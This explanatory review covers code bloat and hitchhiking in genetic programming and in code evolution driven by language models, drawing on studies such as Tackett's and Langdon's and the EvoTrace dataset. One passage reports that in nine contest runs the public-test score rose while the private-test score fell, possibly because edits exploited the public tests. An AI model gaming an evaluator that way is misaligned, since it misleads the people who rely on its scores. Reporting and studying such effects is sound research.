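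The suggestions conflict with one another. Selection has to be strong enough to keep a good block, but slow enough that the block's neighbours do not spread through the whole population with it. Mutation has to be frequent enough to restore lost bits, but this also breaks finished blocks. A large population helps preserve variety, and crossover should combine two good blocks sooner than the algorithm could rediscover either.

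Mitchell and her co-authors tested some of this on a function called R3. They put 24 meaningless bits between neighbouring blocks, which gave crossover 25 places instead of one to cut between two blocks without damaging either. They also raised the population to 2,000 and made the rewards much flatter, so that a string with a completed pair scored 1.4 and a string with a single block scored 1.2. In preliminary runs, hitchhiking fell significantly, and all eight blocks survived somewhere in the population throughout. Inert code helped here by weakening the linkage between blocks, but it is unclear how much of the improvement it caused, because the population and the rewards changed at the same time.

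Another function, R4, kept the flat rewards, dropped the meaningless bits and doubled the string to 128 bits. The genetic algorithm now did better than the hill climber, completing pairs much faster and groups of four neighbouring blocks about twice as often. Neither method completed a group of eight within a million evaluations. Less hitchhiking may explain part of the reversal, but R4 is also harder for the hill climber. It rewards only the largest group completed, so a climber with two separate blocks can lose one without losing points.

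### Useless expressions in evolved programs

Fixed-length bit strings can fill up with wrong bits but cannot grow. *Recombination, selection, and the genetic construction of computer programs* (Tackett, 1994) looked for hitchhiking in genetic programming, which evolves programs as trees. Each branch of a tree is an expression that may contain smaller expressions. Crossover swaps a branch of one program for a branch of another, so the children can be larger or smaller than their parents.

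Tackett made a Royal Road for trees by scoring programs on their form rather than what they computed. The target was the expression (BAZ (BAR Z X) (FOO X Y)), whose names have no meaning. A program scored 0.125 if it contained either of the two inner expressions, 0.25 if it contained BAZ with one of them in the correct place, and 0.5 if it contained the whole target. Only a program that was exactly the target scored 1. He also put useless material in the starting population: functions that appeared in none of the scored patterns, and random numbers, which made up about a quarter of the tips of the trees.

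He then recorded every expression in every generation, along with its number of copies and the average score of the programs that contained it. He ranked the expressions by the highest average each one reached. If useful expressions raise scores, they should rank highest.

In one run, which never produced a perfect program, seven of the nine highest-ranked expressions were worthless. The number 3.360636 ranked first, and at its peak there was more than one copy of it per program. The third-ranked expression, (BAZ 3.360636 (FOO X Y)), was one of the two useful ones, and it shows how the number could have spread. The expression earns 0.25 whatever BAZ's first argument is, and that argument happened to be 3.360636.

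Seven out of nine measures how badly an expression's average score predicts its usefulness, not how much of the code was hitchhiking. Tackett calls any useless expression that gets credit this way a hitchhiker, whether or not it became common. Besides the number, one other worthless expression reached 0.6 copies per program, but the remaining five never exceeded 0.24, so they may have gained credit without spreading much. Some of these five had their highest average scores when they were nearly extinct and the few remaining copies were in good programs.

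Timing separated the useful expressions from the rest more reliably. The complete target reached an average of 0.5 three generations before any other expression did. The worthless expressions caught up later, as they became part of programs that already contained a useful one.

In a second run, a perfect program appeared in generation 12 and swept through the population. It could not carry hitchhikers, because any additional code would have cut its score by at least half. The last highly ranked worthless expressions died out between generations 16 and 18. Few real evaluators are so strict. A test that checks only a program's output gives the same score with or without the extra code.

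### Does spreading junk make programs longer?

Tackett also measured how the average size of programs changed under different kinds of selection. In the usual version, he drew six programs at random and made the best one a parent. For comparison, he chose parents at random. He combined each method with ordinary crossover and with brood selection, in which two parents produce ten children and only the best two survive.

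Programs grew in every combination except random choice of parents with ordinary crossover, where the score had no influence. They also grew with random parents and brood selection, since picking the best two of ten children is a form of selection. In the first few generations, programs grew faster when selection was stronger.

Tackett suggested that hitchhiking was the cause. A useful expression can sit inside any number of larger ones that add nothing to it, and crossover usually moves some of the surrounding code along with it. For example, if the expression is three levels below the top of a tree, crossover can move it whole by cutting at any of four points, and only the lowest cut moves it alone.

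Lee Altenberg, who had first proposed brood selection, offered a rival explanation in 1994. As Tackett reports it, programs may grow because of an asymmetry in crossover, not because of selection. One possible asymmetry is that a program cannot be shorter than some minimum, so random changes in size have more room to go up than down, and the average drifts upward by diffusion. Suppose that all programs start with one line and that each gains or loses a line with equal probability in every generation, except that a program with one line cannot lose it. The average length goes from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, then 2, even though longer programs have no advantage. If this explanation is right, programs should still grow when parents are chosen at random, but Tackett concluded from his result that they do not.

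The result is good evidence against diffusion in Tackett's system, but only limited evidence about other systems. When two trees swap branches, one child gains exactly what the other loses. If both children survive and selection is random, the average size has no tendency to change, apart from any effect of a limit on tree depth. The average can diffuse only with some other source of variation, such as a mutation that inserts or deletes code, and Tackett's runs had no mutation. In a system where a language model writes each new version, nothing keeps the total amount of code constant, so size could drift upward even without selection.

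In the Price equation, the transmission term is zero if crossover leaves the average program size unchanged, so the average can grow only if larger programs leave more copies. Choosing parents at random removed any lasting tendency for larger programs to do so, and growth stopped. But a sweep by itself has no bias toward larger or smaller programs. If the winning program is shorter than average, its descendants lower the average size, even if they also spread some junk.

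Hitchhiking can therefore explain why useless code persists and spreads, but not why programs keep getting longer. Programs keep growing only if the winners of successive sweeps tend to be larger than the programs they replace. Large programs may have an advantage because they contain more expressions and so are more likely to include a useful one. Tackett did not test that possibility separately from theories in which selection favours the inert code itself. His runs could not show unlimited growth, because he capped trees at six levels and growth slowed after two or three generations.

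## Why do evolved programs fill up with code that does nothing?

When programs bloat under ordinary crossover, size must bring some advantage. Most of the added code is inert, so the advantage cannot come from what that code computes. Researchers have offered at least four explanations besides hitchhiking, and they disagree about whether inert code causes the growth or results from it.

### Inert code in a small tree

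Suppose that an algorithm is evolving a program to square a number, and that one program in the population is

IF 2 < 1 THEN x + 7 ELSE −(−(x · x)) + 0 · (x + 5)

As a tree, this program has 18 nodes, one for each operation, number and variable. The three nodes of x · x compute the output, and a programmer could delete the other 15 without changing it. The program never runs x + 7, because 2 is never less than 1. It runs x + 5 but multiplies the result by zero. The two minus signs cancel out.

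Inert code is not always safe from crossover. Crossover can replace x + 7 or x + 5 with anything without altering the output. But a cut at either minus sign removes the working code below it, and replacing the condition 2 < 1 may make the program take the wrong branch. Of the 18 nodes, 15 are inert but only six are safe. In *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, Nordin and Banzhaf (1995) call code that is both inert and safe an "absolute intron".

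They also distinguish global introns, which are inert for every valid input, from local introns, which are inert only for the test cases. One of their examples is a program scored on squaring 0, 1, 2 and 3:

IF x < 4 THEN x · x ELSE 0 + 0

The second branch never runs during the test, so the program gets a perfect score, but a user who enters 10 gets 0.

Nordin and Banzhaf counted inert instructions by replacing each one in turn with an instruction that does nothing and checking whether any output changed. The method misses pairs that cancel out, such as adding 1 and then subtracting it, because removing only one of the two changes the result. According to Nordin and Banzhaf, such pairs are rare after the first few generations, since crossover can easily split them.

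### What growth requires

Riccardo Poli and Nicholas McPhee derived an equation for how the average size of programs changes under ordinary crossover. Let Φ(ℓ) be the share of the population that has ℓ nodes, and p(ℓ) the probability that selection picks a parent of that size. The expected change in the average size μ is

E[Δμ] = Σ ℓ · (p(ℓ) − Φ(ℓ))

where the sum runs over all sizes. Crossover does not appear in the equation because it leaves the average size unchanged.

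This is the Price equation with program size as the trait. If w(ℓ) is the average number of times that selection picks a program of size ℓ, and w̄ is the average for the whole population, then p(ℓ) = Φ(ℓ) · w(ℓ)/w̄. Substituting this gives

E[Δμ] = Σ Φ(ℓ) · ℓ · (w(ℓ) − w̄) / w̄ = Cov(w, ℓ) / w̄

For this covariance to be positive, it is enough that some small programs score badly, even if large programs score no better than the best small ones. According to *Digital Ecosystems* (2009), a single "glitch" among programs that otherwise all score the same can change the average size in an infinite population.

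The 2013 review *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* describes the hitchhiking theory as the argument that fitness must cause program growth, because programs do not grow under random selection. But under ordinary crossover, every other explanation also depends on selection, so Tackett's result with randomly chosen parents does not favour hitchhiking over the others.

### Padding as protection

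Crossover usually does harm. When Nordin and Banzhaf plotted its effects in an early generation, the most common result was a much worse score, and the next most common was no change. Inert code makes harm less likely because it gives crossover more places to land where it cannot break anything. Tackett credited this idea to Andrew Singleton, and Nordin and Banzhaf expressed it as an "effective fitness":

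f_e = f · (1 − p_c · p_d · C_e/C_a)

Here f is the program's score (higher is better), and p_c is the probability that a copy undergoes crossover. C_e is the size of the working code and C_a is the size of the whole program, so C_e/C_a is the chance that crossover lands in working code. p_d is the probability that crossover in working code lowers the score. The product p_c × (C_e/C_a) × p_d is therefore the share of copies that crossover damages, and f_e determines how many copies with the program's behaviour reach the next generation.

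Take a program with 20 working nodes, and let p_c be 0.9 and p_d be 0.8:

| Total nodes | Crossovers that hit working code | Effective fitness ÷ score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.928 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 0.993 |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 0.999 |

If their scores are equal, the program of 200 nodes leaves 45% more undamaged copies than the program of 40. It would still leave slightly more if its score were 31% lower. But the benefit shrinks as programs grow. Growing from 200 nodes to 2,000 adds only 7%, and another tenfold increase adds less than 1%.

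These numbers produce the covariance between size and *w* that growth requires. Suppose that half the population has 40 nodes and half has 200, and that damaged copies leave no descendants. The sizes each differ from their mean of 120 by 80 nodes, and the values of *w*, 0.64 and 0.928, each differ from their mean of 0.784 by 0.144. The covariance is 80 × 0.144 = 11.52. Dividing it by the mean *w* shows that the average size rises by about 15 nodes in one generation, ignoring the changes that crossover makes to individual programs.

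Inert code that protects a program in this way causes more of the program's offspring to work, so it isn't neutral, even though it doesn't change the program's own score. In Sober's terms, there is selection for this code, so it isn't a hitchhiker either.

The same equation favours compact working code. If a 40-node program can do the same job after 10 of its 20 working nodes become inert, its factor rises from 0.64 to 0.82. Keeping all 20 working nodes and adding 40 inert ones has the same effect. Nordin and Banzhaf saw both changes when they evolved 2,000 programs, each a sequence of arithmetic instructions, to fit ten points on a polynomial. Once scores stopped improving rapidly, the working code got shorter. The total length then started to grow exponentially while the working code stayed short, and after generation 15 crossover did less harm.

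That sequence fits the protection theory but does not establish it, since a program that grew for any other reason would also become harder to damage. A better test is to change how destructive variation is. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, compared runs with 80% crossover and 20% mutation against runs with the proportions reversed. They expected crossover to cause more bloat, but the trees grew larger with more mutation. They suggest that mutation was more destructive than crossover, and they cite Terence Soule and Robert Heckendorn, who also found more growth at higher mutation rates in 2002. This is consistent with the protection theory, but mutation may also have added code directly, because in Banzhaf and Bakurov's system it replaces a branch with a newly generated one, which may be larger.

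In *The Struggle for Existence*, Stevenson (2023) avoided this difficulty by removing only the protection. His programs control simulated animals that forage on a grid and reproduce by cloning, without crossover. A program can hold up to 27 instructions, and a mutation alters, adds or deletes one. Under one setting, the animals died after executing two instructions, so any later instructions had no effect.

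At first the program "reproduce, move" took over the population, but after 20,000 generations, longer programs that began with the same two instructions displaced it. A mutation occurred in one birth in 30, regardless of program length. If every instruction is equally likely to mutate, one of the first two mutates in one birth in 30 when the program has two instructions, but in only one birth in 300 when it has 20. When Stevenson then applied the mutation probability to each instruction separately, extra code no longer made mutations in the first two less likely, and the longer programs lost their advantage.

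He presents this as a representative run, and the system is unusual, but it is the most direct evidence that padding can spread because it protects the program. The run also shows that padding protects only if the number of changes per copy does not rise in proportion to the program's length.

### Small deletions and large insertions

According to the removal bias theory, inert code could also make programs grow even if it didn't protect them. Removing a branch from an inert region does no harm only if the whole branch lies inside that region, but the branch that crossover inserts in its place can be any size. According to *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012), inert code tends to lie low in the tree, where branches are smaller than average.

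The squaring program shows how the bias works. Suppose it crosses with a copy of itself, and every node is equally likely to be the cutting point. The average branch has 3.6 nodes, so each child gains 3.6 nodes on average. If the cut falls on one of the six safe nodes, the child loses an average of 1.7 nodes and ends up 1.9 nodes larger than its parent. If the cut falls on one of the other twelve, the child loses an average of 4.5 nodes and ends up 0.9 smaller. Over all possible cuts, the gains and losses balance. But only cuts at those twelve nodes can produce broken programs, and when selection discards these, the average size of the remaining children goes up.

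Stevenson's result suggests that programs can grow without this bias. His mutations add or delete one instruction at a time, so insertions and deletions are the same size, yet longer programs still outcompeted shorter ones when their extra code protected them.

### More long programs than short ones

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on crossover or inert code. As Banzhaf and Bakurov summarise it, once a search stops finding better programs, it mostly accepts new programs that behave the same as the best one found so far. There are far more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour, so the new programs tend to be longer.

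The number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. With four functions that each take two inputs, and six variables, there are 6 programs of one node, 144 of three, 6,912 of five and 414,720 of seven. For larger programs, each additional function multiplies the number by a factor that approaches 96. In a tutorial, Langdon reports that above some threshold length, the proportion of programs that compute a particular function no longer depends on length. If so, the number of programs that compute it also grows almost a hundredfold with every function added above that length.

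A theoretical paper, *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025), counts the inert ways to extend a linear program, whose instructions write their results to a small set of registers. After the last instruction that affects the output, a new instruction is inert unless it writes to a register that holds an output. If a program has eight registers and one holds the output, seven eighths of possible instructions would be inert at that point.

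The theory predicts bloat in any search over variable-length programs, with or without a population. *Digital Ecosystems* likewise describes bloat as inherent in such searches, including simulated annealing, which improves one candidate at a time.

But the abundance of long programs matters only if the search is likely to reach them, and crossover may not be likely to. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) describes how average program size wanders up and down, as if at random, when selection is switched off for many generations. It may even fall so low that only tiny trees remain, and crossover between tiny trees cannot produce large ones. If the abundance of long programs were enough to cause growth, the average should have kept rising. Under ordinary crossover, growth also requires selection to remove small programs more often than large ones.

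Stephen Dignum and Poli offered a reason why programs grow. Ordinary crossover does not change the average size, but it spreads the sizes out, producing many short programs and a few very long ones. Suppose that four children have 1, 3, 5 and 27 nodes, an average of 9. If a program needs at least five nodes to score well, selection discards the first two, and the average of the others is 16. The next round of crossover spreads the sizes out around this higher average, and selection again removes the shortest programs.

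This is the crossover bias theory. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* gives a similar account, in which children are on average as large as their parents but short ones usually score poorly. Banzhaf and Bakurov report that Dignum and Poli tested their model of program lengths in experiments and found that programs bloat if only those above some minimum size can score reasonably well, and bloat more if crossover can spread the sizes out before selection begins.

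This theory does not require the extra nodes to be inert or to protect anything. It explains why programs get longer but not why the added code does nothing.

### Does inert code cause the growth?

If inert code drives growth through protection or removal bias, preventing it from spreading should slow growth. Luke (2000), in *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, tested this with inviable code, the kind of intron that researchers had most closely linked to growth, and found that the trees grew more. Luke argues that tree growth makes inviable code more common, and that introns are only a symptom of whatever makes the trees grow.

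*Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (2003) offers an alternative explanation, based on how far from the top of the tree a change occurs. A deep change is less likely to reduce the child's chance of survival. Deep changes also tend to occur in large parents and to remove small branches, both of which make the child larger. Selection therefore favours larger children, whether or not the code at the cutting point is inert.

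The code only has to matter less as it gets deeper. Suppose a program adds to *x* a tenth of a second expression, which adds to *x* a tenth of a third, and so on for several levels. Every level affects the output, but a change at the fourth level has at most a thousandth of the effect of the same change at the first.

Streeter (2003) argues in *The Root Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* that code growth requires a build-up of "resilience", roughly a tree's ability to withstand changes. This seems closer to the protection theory, but it is compatible with Luke's result, because a resilient tree may contain no inert code and instead consist of many parts that each contribute a little.

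Luke's experiment is good evidence that programs can grow without inviable code in tree-based genetic programming. It is weaker evidence against protection in general as a cause of growth, because a tree without inviable code may still have other parts that crossover can change without doing much harm. Langdon's long runs indicate that these parts can provide most of the protection.

### Evolving programs for a million generations

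Langdon evolved programs for the six-input multiplexer, a standard problem in which two inputs determine which of the other four the program should output. The programs used only AND, OR, NAND and NOR, and he scored them on all 64 combinations of inputs. Each population had 500 program trees, and crossover produced every child, with no mutation. The only limit on size was a million nodes.

In the first run, every program in the population had a perfect score by generation 312, but the trees kept growing until generation 5,355, when crossover produced one that exceeded the limit and the run ended. The working code averaged only 497 nodes. One tree from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 affected the output, and another from generation 500 had 16,831, of which 141 did. By generation 4,000, the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but all the working code in the population fitted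 into the same 721 positions near the top of the tree. Almost all the programs had 82 of these nodes in common.

Branches with a constant output surrounded the working code. If a large branch always returns 0 on the 64 tests, changes inside it have no effect on the score as long as it still returns 0. Langdon distinguishes such branches from strict introns, where no change can affect the output. In the 500 generations after the whole population first reached a perfect score, 99.6% of crossovers changed only code inside branches with a constant output. About one in 260 of these crossovers lowered the score, compared with about two in five of the others.

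Large trees produce such branches easily, because each operation tends to lose information about the inputs. Langdon measures the information in a node's output over the 64 tests as

S = −64 · (p · log₂ p + q · log₂ q)

bits, where p is the fraction of tests on which the output is 1 and q the fraction on which it is 0. An input is 1 on half the tests, so it has 64 bits. AND combines two different inputs into an output that is 1 on only a quarter of the tests, which has 51.9 bits. Repeated many times, this can reduce the information to zero, which means that the output is constant. Constant branches are therefore a likely consequence of deep trees, as Luke's account would predict, but they also protect the working code.

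After generation 312, about a third of the generations contained only perfect programs, and most of the rest had just a few failures. Those few failures were enough to keep the trees growing. Langdon examined 6,695 children that scored less than perfectly although both their parents were perfect. In 90% of cases, the parent that supplied the top of the tree was smaller than average. Such a parent had less inert code, so crossover was more likely to damage the working code in its child. Selection then removed the child, which was usually also small. Both the protection theory and the crossover bias theory predict that selection will remove small programs, but the link to the parent's size favours the protection theory.

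This also suggests a limit to bloat. If crossover is equally likely to cut at any node, the expected number of cuts in working code per generation is the population size multiplied by the size of the working code and divided by the size of the trees. Growth should lose its cause when this number falls below about one, which happens near

tree size ≈ population size × size of the working code

For 500 programs with 497 working nodes each, that is about 250,000 nodes. Above that size, most generations contain no failures, so nothing favours large trees and their size varies at random. If the trees shrink far enough, failures reappear and growth resumes.

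Langdon tested the prediction with ten runs of up to 100,000 generations, using populations of 50 and no limit on size. He expected bloat to stop at around 25,000 nodes. The median of the average tree size was 42,507, which is fairly close, so the formula roughly predicts where steady growth stops. It does not predict how large a tree can get. The largest tree in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end of every run the average size had fallen to 6% or less of that maximum.

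It may not hold where scores can always improve a little. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, evolved formulas to fit 48 points on the curve x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x². A program's score was its average error, which crossover could change by tiny amounts. In all ten runs with a population of 4,000, a tree reached the limit of 15 million nodes within 12,000 generations. Between generations 10 and 1,000, average tree size grew roughly as a power of the number of generations, with exponents from 1.1 to 1.9. At an exponent of 1.2, ten times as many generations produce trees about 16 times as large.

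Smaller populations left enough memory for even larger trees. One run with 500 programs lasted 111,582 generations, and its last improvement came 2,819 generations before the end. After that, an average of 0.38 programs per generation had worse scores, yet the average tree size still doubled. With populations of 48, four of eleven runs reached a million generations, and the largest trees had nearly 400 million nodes. Langdon and Banzhaf saw no clear end to bloat in the larger populations and left open whether it would stop.

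One of the smallest populations did not bloat. Within a few generations it settled on a small tree that crossover could reproduce reliably, and for a million generations more than 90% of its programs had five nodes. This would be expected if growth depends on larger programs being harder to damage, because a small program that is already hard to damage gains little from growing. Two other runs found similar small trees but, after thousands of generations, found bloated versions of them.

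### How much of a tree does the program need?

Langdon's evolved programs were almost entirely inert, but his runs were much longer than ordinary ones. Banzhaf and Bakurov ran populations of 100 programs for 100 generations on five real-world prediction problems, with no limit on tree depth. They extracted what they call the phenotype, the part of each tree that determines its output. Their method computes the output of every branch on the training data. If two branches give the same outputs, it replaces the larger with the smaller, and repeats this until no matches remain.

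The exact phenotypes were between a third and a half the size of the original trees. This probably underestimates how much code was unnecessary, because the method can replace a branch only with another that already exists in the same tree. For example, it could not replace a 50-node branch that computes x + 1 with the shorter expression unless x + 1 also appeared elsewhere in the tree.

The study also reports a 10- to 20-fold reduction for approximate phenotypes, which were made by treating branches with similar outputs as equivalent and so do not compute the same thing as the original programs. The approximate versions of the best programs scored worse than the originals and hardly improved over the run. In one example, the coarser approximations consisted of a single node. The larger figure therefore includes code that affected the result, so it overstates the amount of inert code.

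The exact phenotypes grew too, though much more slowly than the full trees. Their growth matters for overfitting. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) treats growth in program size as expanding the set of formulas the algorithm can choose from, which may increase the risk of fitting noise in the training data. Padding that is inert for every input cannot change a prediction, so the risk must come from growth in the working code or from branches that are inert only during training.

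### What is left for hitchhiking to explain

Inert code can hitchhike only while the change that carries it is still spreading. In Langdon's first multiplexer run, no program could improve its score after generation 312 because every program had a perfect one. Any later growth came from chance and small differences in how often crossover damaged offspring, not from hitchhiking. Earlier in the run, when better programs were still displacing worse ones, hitchhiking could have contributed, but the study did not measure how much.

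A program can also contain a high proportion of inert code without growing. Cartesian genetic programming encodes a program as a fixed number of connected nodes. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) explains that this limits bloat because the encoding cannot get longer. But many of the nodes may still be inert, and they can hitchhike with the useful ones when a successful program spreads.

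Protection and hitchhiking can act on the same code. Suppose a program gains a branch of 1,000 nodes that always returns 0, and the branch spreads because most crossovers now land inside it. Selection favours the branch for its size and constant output. It makes no difference whether a node inside the branch reads x + 5 or x + 9, so that detail hitchhikes. Hitchhiking can therefore explain which inert code a population shares, while the other theories explain why there is so much of it.

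## How much of the code that language models add is needed?

The explanations for bloat in classical genetic programming mostly assume that changes are random. A language model reads the program and chooses what to edit, so a long program isn't less likely to break merely because it has more places to cut. It may even be more likely to break, since a model can misunderstand long, cluttered code. Removal bias and crossover bias should also weaken, because both arise from random exchanges of branches.

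Two causes of growth remain. More long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, although a model does not choose among them at random. A model can also add 50 lines without deleting any, so programs may grow even without selection.

Hitchhiking should become easier when a language model writes the changes. A classical mutation alters one point in a program, whereas a model asked for a better version may replace the search method, adjust four constants and add a cache in the same reply. These changes are then linked, like the search tool and the retry loop. With *n* separate changes there are 2ⁿ possible versions, but the evaluator scores only the one with none of the changes and the one with all of them.

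Some systems give the model a chance to separate the changes later. *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks* (2026) describes AntEvolve, in which the model bases each new program on several of the best ones found so far. The model could copy a good search tool from one program and leave out the faulty retry loop beside it, which would be a deliberate form of crossover. But if all the programs in the prompt inherited the loop from a common ancestor, the model has no version without it to copy from and must recognise the loop as a fault. AntEvolve also archives the programs it accepts regardless of score, so a weak one can still become a parent.

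### What 121 searches added

The largest set of evidence on the code these searches produce is EvoTrace, the dataset from *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). It contains 121 runs of four systems: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. Five language models wrote the edits, and each run lasted 100 iterations. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical problems, such as packing circles, solved in Python. The other ten are programming contest problems in C++, where a judge scores each solution. The runs produced 10,672 different programs. GEPA rejected 1,708 of its 2,137 programs, while the other three systems accepted all of theirs.

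The programs grew little. In the median mathematics run, the best program at the end had 1.33 times as many lines and 1.70 times as many numerical constants as the initial one. The contest programs started much larger and finished at about their original length.

This growth is small compared with that in the classical runs, but the lineages were also very short. Only six edits separated the initial program from the final best one in the median mathematics run, and only four in the median contest run. Most of the rest of the 100 iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to the final best program. If six edits make a program 1.33 times as long, each adds about 5%, and 100 successive edits at that rate would make it more than 100 times as long. There is no evidence that the rate would hold for that long, but six edits are too few to tell. The growth also doesn't count as bloat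 if the extra lines raised the score, and the study does not report how many of them were inert.

The evidence that edits bundle several changes together is more direct. A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine kinds, such as tuning a constant, fixing a bug, adding a component or removing one. About two thirds of the edits contained two or more kinds of change, and about 15% contained three or more. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels matched exactly for about three quarters of them. These figures probably understate the bundling, because an edit that changes ten constants counts as only one kind of change.

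For example, one of the published edits changed a program that places points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The edit deleted the final phase of the search, cut the number of restarts from 35 to 25, lengthened each restart from 250,000 steps to 280,000, and altered two settings that control how readily the search accepts a worse arrangement. The score rose by 0.067. Even if these were the only five changes, they could be combined in 32 ways, and the evaluator had scored only two of them. The deleted phase may have been harmful, or it may have been useful and its deletion hitchhiked with the better settings.

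Pelleriti and colleagues also calculated which kinds of edit were most likely to raise the score. Adding or removing an external library had the highest odds ratio (3.58), followed by making the code more efficient (1.61) and replacing a core part of the algorithm (1.55). Tuning constants was the most common kind of change but not among the most helpful. These ratios have the same weakness as the average scores Tackett used to rank expressions, since the ratio for one kind of change can include the effects of other changes made with it. In the study's main example, an edit that imported two libraries also replaced the algorithm. The external-library category was also the one where the model's labels agreed poorly with the researcher's.

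### Lines that come back

In the median run, about 30% of the lines that the model added matched lines the same lineage had already deleted, typically about five iterations earlier. One program lost the line that set its cooling rate to 0.99992, regained it four iterations later, then lost and regained it again. The main text describes the matches as byte-for-byte identical, but according to the appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact matches may be lower. The overall share of matching lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some rise is expected because the list of deleted lines keeps growing.

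These repeats make linkage less permanent than in a microbe, where exact reversals are rare. A model can delete a line and restore it within a few iterations, so a hitchhiker in model-written code is easier to lose but may also return.

Language models also add a fifth possible history for a surviving line. A line may be common because the model keeps writing it, whether or not the evaluator rewards it and whatever else is in the program. If the same line appears in the first and last programs of a lineage, it may have been there throughout, or it may have disappeared and been written again by the model. Only the intermediate versions can show which happened.

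Searching for repeated mutations worked well in yeast, but the model's habits also make this method less reliable for code. The same line may appear in several independent runs because the model tends to write it, whether or not it is useful.

A replay experiment suggests that many details of a successful program are unnecessary. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that had each set a new best score in their run, and gave a model each program's original prompt ten more times. The replays almost never reproduced the original program, but in the median case they earned 76% of its score. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on the original program's exact lines, although the missing 24% could reflect details that mattered.

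### Replaceable code and inert code

A second experiment tested how much of the later progress the search could have achieved by changing only the constants in its programs. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and kept their structure fixed. They tuned the constants, a median of six per program, with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. Each program got 24 evaluations.

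Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. The tuned scores of 15 of them were also compared with the best score of the complete run, and 13 matched or beat it. In one run of the triangle task, the full search reached 0.521, while an intermediate program reached 0.886 after tuning. A longer search over the constants might have found better settings, so these results are a lower limit on what tuning can do.

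They show that later edits were often replaceable, at least on the mathematics tasks where the comparison was made. The code those edits added can still contribute to the program's score. Suppose an intermediate program scores 50, a new component raises it to 60, and better constants would have raised it to 62 without the component. The component wasn't needed to gain 10 points, but deleting it from the accepted program would still lower the score by 10. Selection favoured the component for its own effect, so it is not a hitchhiker.

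Deleting the code and running the evaluator again would distinguish the two cases. The abstract lists removing program components among the intended uses of EvoReplay, the software that accompanies the dataset, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports the result of any removal. The share of inert or harmful code in these programs therefore remains unmeasured, and the figures above cannot be used to estimate it.

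Code can also raise the evaluator's score without helping with the task. The contest problems have private tests that the search never used. When the researchers ran these tests on 30 combinations of system and problem, the private score had fallen in nine cases although the public score had risen. Either an edit raised the public score by exploiting something particular to the public tests, or a separate change that lowered the private score hitchhiked with one that raised the public score. The totals do not show which explanation is correct.

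### What a model does when nothing selects

Tackett separated the effect of selection from that of crossover by choosing parents at random. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran a similar experiment with language models in *Mutation Without Variation*. They gave a model a short program that steers an agent around a grid and asked for a mutated version. They accepted any valid program it returned, then gave that program back to the model to mutate, repeating this for 300 edits. Because no evaluator selected among the programs, no change could survive by hitchhiking on a beneficial one.

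They counted how many different programs each chain visited, and how many different forms, which they call skeletons. A program's form is its tree structure with every action, direction and test replaced by a placeholder, so two programs that differ only in whether the agent turns left or right have the same form.

In the main comparison, they tried 50 wordings of the request with three initial programs, which gave 150 chains. The median chain visited about ten forms, and 87% of the chains visited fewer than 20. For comparison, they ran 150 chains of classical mutation, which replaces a random branch with a newly generated one. They then repeated four of the requests 30 times each, all from the same initial program:

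| How the program changed | Different programs | Different forms |
|---|---|---|
| Classical mutation | about 270 | 143 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

Most chains soon settled into short loops, and some alternated between two programs for most of the run. The recycling in EvoTrace is probably due at least partly to the model's own tendencies, because similar loops appear when nothing is scored. Selection could also have contributed, by returning the search to settings that had scored well.

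Gurkan and colleagues did not measure program size, but their counts limit how many sizes a chain could contain. A form fixes the number of nodes in the tree, so a chain with two forms contains programs of at most two sizes. Chains that visited fewer than 20 forms in 300 edits cannot have kept growing. So repeated editing by a model does not necessarily make programs longer, even when the model is free to add code.

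This is only weak evidence that bloat would not occur in a real search. Chains that explored widely could have grown. Classical mutation offers no useful comparison here, because the researchers capped its trees at a depth of four to prevent growth. The models also had no reason to add components, because they were asked to mutate a program rather than raise a score, the task that gave the models in EvoTrace a reason to do so.

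The results varied widely between models. In single chains with each of four requests, Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as six programs, all of the same form, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited as many as 301 programs and 225 forms. Both models tested with and without reasoning explored more with it. Systems that use reasoning models may therefore be less prone to return to familiar code.

The experiment leaves out behaviour as well as size. One of the three initial programs tells the agent to move forward whether or not there is a wall on its right. The test for the wall has no effect, and a model that understands the code might well delete it. The study did not track whether the models did so, which would be more informative about bloat than the number of forms.

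### Taking an agent apart

The most systematic removal experiments so far have been on agents rather than evolved programs. In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided four agent harnesses into modules that they could switch off separately, such as tools, blocks of instructions and methods of summarising the conversation. All four harnesses used the same language model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

They first removed each module alone and ran the remaining harness once on 30 to 50 development tasks. They protected the modules whose removal appeared to lower performance, and ranked the others by how much their removal changed the number of tokens used (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes). They then removed the unprotected modules in groups, usually of three, starting with those that seemed to save the fewest tokens or waste the most, and removed the protected modules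 last. They tested each version three times on a separate set of tasks.

| Harness and benchmark | Modules | Complete | Best reduced version | All modules removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, general questions (GAIA) | 27 | 29.44% | 35.00%, with 3 left | 14.44% |
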